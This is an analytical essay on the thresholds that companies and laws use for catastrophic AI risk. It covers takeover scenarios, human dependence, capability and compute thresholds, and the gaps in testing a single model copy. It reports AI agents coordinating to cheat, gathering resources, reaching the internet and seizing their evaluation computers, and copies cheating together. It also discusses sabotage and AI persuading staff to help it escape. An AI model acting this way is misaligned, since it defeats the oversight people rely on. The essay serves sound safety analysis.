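An AI's dependence on human workers mainly protects people from extinction, and only if the AI cares about its own future. An attack that killed 10 million people would leave more than enough workers to run the power stations. An AI could also take control of the world and leave its workers alive, as Cotra acknowledges.

Software might pay technicians to do physical work for it. Technicians are already paid to keep data centres running for owners they have never met. If AIs gained control of the companies, most technicians would probably keep turning up to work, at least until they learned what had happened. If workers then refused to run the power stations that supply the data centres, homes and hospitals would lose that supply too. Workers could disconnect the data centres alone, but they would have to agree to do it, and the AIs could offer more money to anyone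 who didn't.

Coercion would be harder. According to AI Impacts' essay, an AI might enslave or persuade the people with the necessary skills until it had learned those skills itself, but it would need the cooperation of people all over the world, which is much harder than winning over a chosen few. Lee can imagine a society in which AI makes all the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

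The number of indispensable people therefore affects how safe everyone is. Tens of millions of workers in many countries would be very hard to threaten or bribe in secret. Cotra warns that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. She wants researchers to work out the current number and track it as automation spreads. Lee doubts that it could fall to thousands while AI still needed anyone, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. If an essential mineral comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the machines can't.

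## Which thresholds do safety policies and laws use, and what do they miss?

AI companies and governments can't directly measure how close an AI is to being able to take over the world, so they choose something easier to measure and act when it reaches a set level. Leading companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that trigger extra safeguards or restrictions. Some of these compare AI with one person and others with a company's whole research staff. Nearly all describe what a model can do rather than what a million copies of it could do.

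### Ability, risk and computing power

A capability threshold limits what an AI may be able to do before its developer adds safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast this with a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe the harm may be. American aviation authorities, for example, want failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely to happen at most once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators do not accept more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year that a plant will kill a member of the public.

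Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm is what people want to avoid. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that needs a low estimate to release its product has a reason to produce one. They recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then working out which abilities would raise risk above that level, and using those abilities as the thresholds for everyday decisions.

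The second step depends on much more than the AI. Suppose a government will accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an engineered pandemic, and expects 1,000 people a year to try to start one. The most an AI can acceptably add to each person's chance of success is then about one in a million. If 10,000 people try, that limit falls to one in ten million, so the capability threshold should be ten times stricter for the same AI.

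Some laws instead use the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. This number is convenient because developers can predict it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

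### Whom do the companies compare AI with?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has four thresholds, each with a different comparison:

- An AI could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons.
- An AI could take the place of one of the few hundred specialists whose help a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon of that kind, with effects as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse.
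- People rely heavily on an AI that has access to sensitive systems and is moderately good at acting alone and in secret, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely.
- An AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels of ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, covers similar ground and adds manipulation. Their thresholds fall into the same groups:

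| What the AI does | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps one person or a small team | known chemical or biological weapons | known biological or chemical weapons | weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks |
| Does the work of one worker | a leading weapons specialist | a research assistant for each researcher | no such threshold |
| Replaces or speeds up a research effort | all its researchers, or double the pace | five times the pace | any team working on AI, or a much faster pace |

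The weapons thresholds are low because an AI can make a catastrophe more likely without surpassing anyone, by giving more people the ability to start a pandemic.

The companies set their thresholds for AI research much higher. Anthropic's is met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly explains much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

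An AI reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. Google DeepMind has one threshold for an AI that can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at a similar cost, and another for an AI whose use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

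Only OpenAI's High level is close to the individual threshold, but a model could reach it by helping researchers a great deal without being able to replace any of them. The other thresholds mostly concern a team or a company, which makes them collective thresholds within a single field. A model could pass all of them and still be very bad at running a shop.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are also further apart than they look. Anthropic reworded its threshold this spring because readers could have taken an earlier version to mean doubling researchers' productivity rather than progress. If n times as much research labour makes progress n^0.4 times as fast, Anthropic's doubling would take 5.7 times as much labour and OpenAI's fivefold speedup would take 56 times as much. An AI could therefore make every researcher three times as productive without reaching either threshold.

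Doubling the rate of AI progress more than doubles a year's gains, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of extra computing power and better algorithms multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. At twice that rate, two years of progress fit into one, so the scale grows by a factor of 81 rather than 18.

### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic says it has now met its threshold for AI research, though not with any model it has released. METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at the company is close to the doubling that the policy describes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought the company had already passed the threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

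Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document published the day before, in which the company judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The company called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

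Counting expected progress is sensible, because waiting for a finished model to pass a test could leave too little time to respond. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He defended withholding METR's most important evidence, saying it could have helped competitors. METR also depends on the companies it examines, because they decide how much access it gets.

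Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company will work on much stronger security, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models for hidden goals. It must get an outside review if its public risk report leaves out important information. Anthropic lists stricter measures for the whole industry, such as showing that even the best-equipped governments couldn't steal a dangerous model and that even a company's own chief executive couldn't misuse one. It won't promise to meet these alone, because it thinks that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

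The one exception is that if Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will rarely have such evidence, because it and OpenAI are together at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current policy abandons earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. His position is reasonable if competitors would continue regardless, but it means that the threshold serves more to warn of risk than to slow or stop development.

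On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. If a new generation takes four months, a 14-day wait adds about 12% to the cycle, while his recommended wait would add 50% to 75%. If AI shortened the cycle to four weeks, a 14-day wait would add 50%. The wait would therefore do the most good when progress was fastest, but the company would also be under the most pressure to shorten it then.

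### Persuasion drops out of one framework and enters another

AI now beats elite debaters at changing strangers' minds, but the three companies disagree about whether to have a threshold for persuasion at all.

OpenAI's original framework, published in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of danger. The highest level of persuasion risk was an AI able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for the severe risks the framework covers. It now relies on other rules, including limits on using its models for political campaigns.

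Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The threshold isn't defined by comparison with humans, so beating a champion debater wouldn't be enough to reach it, and a less persuasive model might reach it if it talked to enough people.

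Anthropic has no persuasion threshold, but it mentions manipulation as a reason to distrust its own evidence. The company warns that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, people must consider that the AI may have tampered with what they are reading.

OpenAI's approach is reasonable for dealing with customers who want to run a propaganda campaign, because the company can refuse or ban them. It offers much less protection against a model that tries to win over one of the company's own engineers, since the engineer isn't breaking any rule by talking to it. Google DeepMind's threshold could in principle cover that case, but Google DeepMind's published experiments measured how paid strangers responded to advice about policy, money and health. That is very different from persuading an employee to help an AI escape.

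### Each human, or all together, in law

The EU's AI Act compares AI models with each other rather than with people. It applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model close to the most advanced ones therefore qualifies, whether those models are as capable as a schoolchild or far more capable than any laboratory.

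The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tells companies how they can comply with the AI Act. It names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The manipulation risk covers both "large populations" and "high-stakes decision-makers", so it includes the case of an AI that needs only a few helpers. But companies that sign the code set their own levels of acceptable risk, which they must define at least partly by a model's capabilities.

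California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets thresholds for both computing power and harm. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he adopted the same figures because several frontier AI laws use them.

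Kaj Sotala's threshold of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times the law's threshold of 50. Anthropic deliberately doesn't use the legal figure in its policy, where "catastrophic" means something like a threat to human existence or to global stability. The low figure does no harm, because a law that covers smaller disasters also covers larger ones. The law's threshold for computing power is weaker, because models below it fall outside the definition however capable they are. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the company's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computing than this threshold.

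The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work alone for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. The bill doesn't specify whether "human" means one person or everybody. One person is the more natural reading, since "cognitive performance" usually describes an individual and "matches or exceeds" includes systems that only equal human performance. Most researchers would call such a system AGI.

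In a 2025 draft treaty, MIRI proposed a very different definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if its abilities are so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is close to a collective threshold, because the AI would have to defeat everyone's efforts to stop it. But destroying humanity is one task, and an AI might manage it with a few extraordinary abilities and many ordinary ones.

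| Text | AI compared with | Each human or all together? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the most advanced AI models | neither |
| SB 53 | a number of operations and an amount of harm | neither |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | human performance in most domains | unclear, probably each human |
| MIRI's draft treaty | what it would take to destroy humanity | roughly, all together |

Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets MIRI's definition. The draft treaty therefore relies on computing power too, and bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's figure. By design, this limit would stop development long before anyone expected an AI to be able to destroy humanity. But the definition would then matter little in practice, because a court would count operations and never have to decide how superhuman an AI was.

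The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would have more influence on a case, but it is vague. A company could argue that its model isn't superintelligent because humanity as a whole can still do more, and a regulator could call a system superintelligent even if it is no better than an office worker.

### What a test of one copy leaves out

Even if a company gets the comparison right and its model passes every test, the company still knows little about what will happen when it runs the model at scale. The danger also depends on how many copies run, how fast they work, what they can access and how strong people's defences are.

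Behaviour that is too rare to show up in testing can become common when a company runs many copies of a model. If a company watches 1,000 copies for a month each, or 83 copy-years in total, and none attempts sabotage, a standard statistical rule puts the true rate at anywhere up to 3 ÷ 83, or about one attempt for every 28 copy-years. If the company then ran 1.6 million copies for a year, there could be up to 58,000 attempts, even though the test found none. To be confident of no more than about one attempt in that year, the company would need about 4.8 million copy-years of testing, three times the 1.6 million copy-years of use.

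Most of these attempts would presumably be feeble, and monitoring would catch many of them. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, but copies of one model might behave perfectly until an unusual opportunity arose and then all respond to it in the same way. Testing under ordinary conditions would not reveal this.

Groups can also behave differently from their members. In Vaid's experiments, copies that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes networks that could be generally capable even if none of their members were. Such a network might contain no model that had reached any company's threshold.

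Something like this may already have happened. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien describe large groups of OpenAI's agents that, over the summer, coordinated to cheat on tasks, obtain resources and reach the internet, and even chose leaders. These writers have long predicted disaster, so their account may be somewhat exaggerated. But Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks the attack on Hugging Face unfolded much as a takeover attempt would. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the agents took control of the computers running their own evaluation. The main differences from a takeover attempt were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

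The faster an AI works, the less time people have to notice a problem. A copy that works 100 times as fast as a person does 40 hours of work in 24 minutes. Tests that measure only whether a model completes a task give the same score whether it takes a minute or a day, but a supervisor could interrupt only the slower model.

For some dangers, an AI's access matters as much as its ability, and Anthropic's policy accounts for this better than most. Its threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, requires only moderate skill at acting alone and in secret. The other criteria are how much people rely on the system and what it can access. A company could therefore cross this threshold without training a new model, by giving an old one more authority.

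METR has begun to assess AI in the same way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and the risk that some might start operating outside the companies' control. This kind of assessment can cover factors that a benchmark score can't, such as passwords, monitoring and the number of agents at work.

Better defences can lower the risk from an AI model without any change to the model. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These fixes made each of its models a little less dangerous, though none would have scored differently on a hacking test. Poor safeguards or an open release can also raise the risk. Casper expects a large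 AI-enabled terrorist attack to come from a model with poor safeguards or one that anybody can download, so how a model is released can matter more than its score.

The EU's code of practice does list many of these factors, including the number of users, the ability to run a model in parallel, its access to tools, its interactions with other AI systems and the balance between attack and defence. Companies that sign the code should consider these factors when they assess risk. But the code has no formula for combining them with a capability score, so each company decides how much difference they make.

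### The AI Collective

An employee of the EU's AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, has described a case in which testing each copy would show nothing alarming. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* takes its name from the initials of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the essay tries to refute the claim in the book's title. The argument runs as follows:

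1. Some people are clever and cooperative enough that billions of simulated copies of them, running at 100 times human speed, would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability.
2. Some of these people are also kind enough that their copies probably wouldn't kill everyone.
3. With methods similar to today's, developers could probably train an AI about as clever, cooperative and kind as one of these people under normal conditions.
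4. Billions of copies of that AI at 100 times human speed, which the essay calls an AI Collective, could also surpass humanity.
5. The collective would be a superintelligence, and with sensible precautions it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

The fifth step depends on what superintelligence means. The book compares it with "any human", which seems to mean any individual. MIRI's online introduction describes AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Since no individual has an economy or an army, this suggests a comparison with humanity. The collective would satisfy both definitions, although each member would be only as able as one clever person.

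Even one billion copies, each thinking at 100 times human speed, would do 100 billion years of human thinking in a year, or 12.5 times as much as everyone alive. Coordination losses could easily cancel out an advantage of that size, but the essay assumes "billions" of copies, and they would also finish each step much sooner than people could.

Yudkowsky and Soares place the danger at the point where AI becomes able to take over, and argue that people get only one chance to be ready for it. In this scenario, the developer reaches that point by running more copies of a familiar model at higher speed, without training a dangerous new one. Researchers could have studied a single copy safely for years, because one copy, like the clever person it resembles, could not take over the world.

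The precautions rely mostly on the copies watching one another. Each copy would run for no more than 20 years of its own time, most would run for less than one, and newer copies would review the older ones' work. At 100 times human speed, 20 years pass in 73 days and one year in less than four days, so people would be watching copies that had all been running for less than three months.

Several commenters doubted that good behaviour would survive the change of scale. One argued that if a model is kind partly because it deals with people, its kindness may not last when each copy meets people a thousand times less often. Another noted that when developers leave today's chatbots talking to each other for a long time, the conversation drifts into strange mysticism. The essayist suggested adding fresh copies to keep the others on topic. A good reply from the commenter's side was that a text able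 to derail one copy would probably derail every new copy too, so replacing them might only select for ideas that spread better.

The hardest objection to test is that a model could have learned to be nice while it ran alone at normal speed and to take over once it was part of a huge, fast collective. The writer thinks training would probably reveal such a strategy in an AI of human ability. That may be true of a deliberate plan, but even with no plan, the model might respond to power in a way that nobody, including the model, could have predicted from its behaviour without power.

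Another commenter expected the collective to break up. People with opposing political aims would try to recruit parts of it, and copies that sought more resources would multiply faster than the rest. Large organisations also often produce results that none of their members want. Restarting the copies frequently might prevent some of this, but the collective would then be at a disadvantage against a rival that never restarted and so got more done.

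Others thought the essay missed the point. One compared it to answering a warning about nuclear war by pointing out that countries could fire all their missiles into the ocean. The essay's writer largely agreed, saying that real companies would be in a race and that relying on such a collective would be "deeply irresponsible", but still put the chance that it would fail at no more than 90%.

The writer and the critics agreed that safety tests on one copy would not settle whether the collective was safe, and that agreement matters more here than whether the book's title is literally true. They disagreed about whether good behaviour would probably carry over from one copy to the collective. The only way anyone offered to find out was to run larger groups and watch them.

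Existing policies would only partly catch such a change. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one poses significantly more risk. It must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But running ten times as many copies of a model already in a report doesn't automatically require a new report. Between two reports, a collective running at 100 times human speed would go through the equivalent of 25 to 50 years at human speed.

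### Low risk, for now

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. The company's best task-based tests of AI research ability could also no longer distinguish between its strongest models, which were scoring near the top.

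Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on the claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have seriously bad goals that they pursue everywhere without anyone knowing. A third claim is that if the models misbehave only in certain circumstances, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if abilities or behaviour change suddenly as models get larger, or if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

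In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good goals. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

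Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they judged the report's argument more than Anthropic's models.

Whether a model's limited abilities are reassuring depends on which ability would make it dangerous. A model that fails at a fifth of short research tasks is nowhere near able to outwit everyone who works at Anthropic. But the same failures are much less reassuring if the danger begins when thousands of copies inside the company can each make small, hard-to-notice changes to the next model's training, because the copies can try again and only some of the changes have to work.

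Anthropic chose a fairly cautious threshold for this danger. A model meets it if it can carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, even if it couldn't take over the world. This lets the company warn of the danger earlier than a test for takeover would, but the threshold is harder to assess because successful sabotage might leave no evidence.

Whatever the threshold, a finding that models aren't yet capable enough to reach it also goes out of date. It has to be made again for each new model, and whenever a company runs more copies of an old model, speeds it up or gives it more access. METR judged the models of mid-July and published its review on 20 October. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grew by about 85% in between. A finding that the company's safeguards worked well, or that its models had good goals, might have carried over to the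 next generation at least in part.
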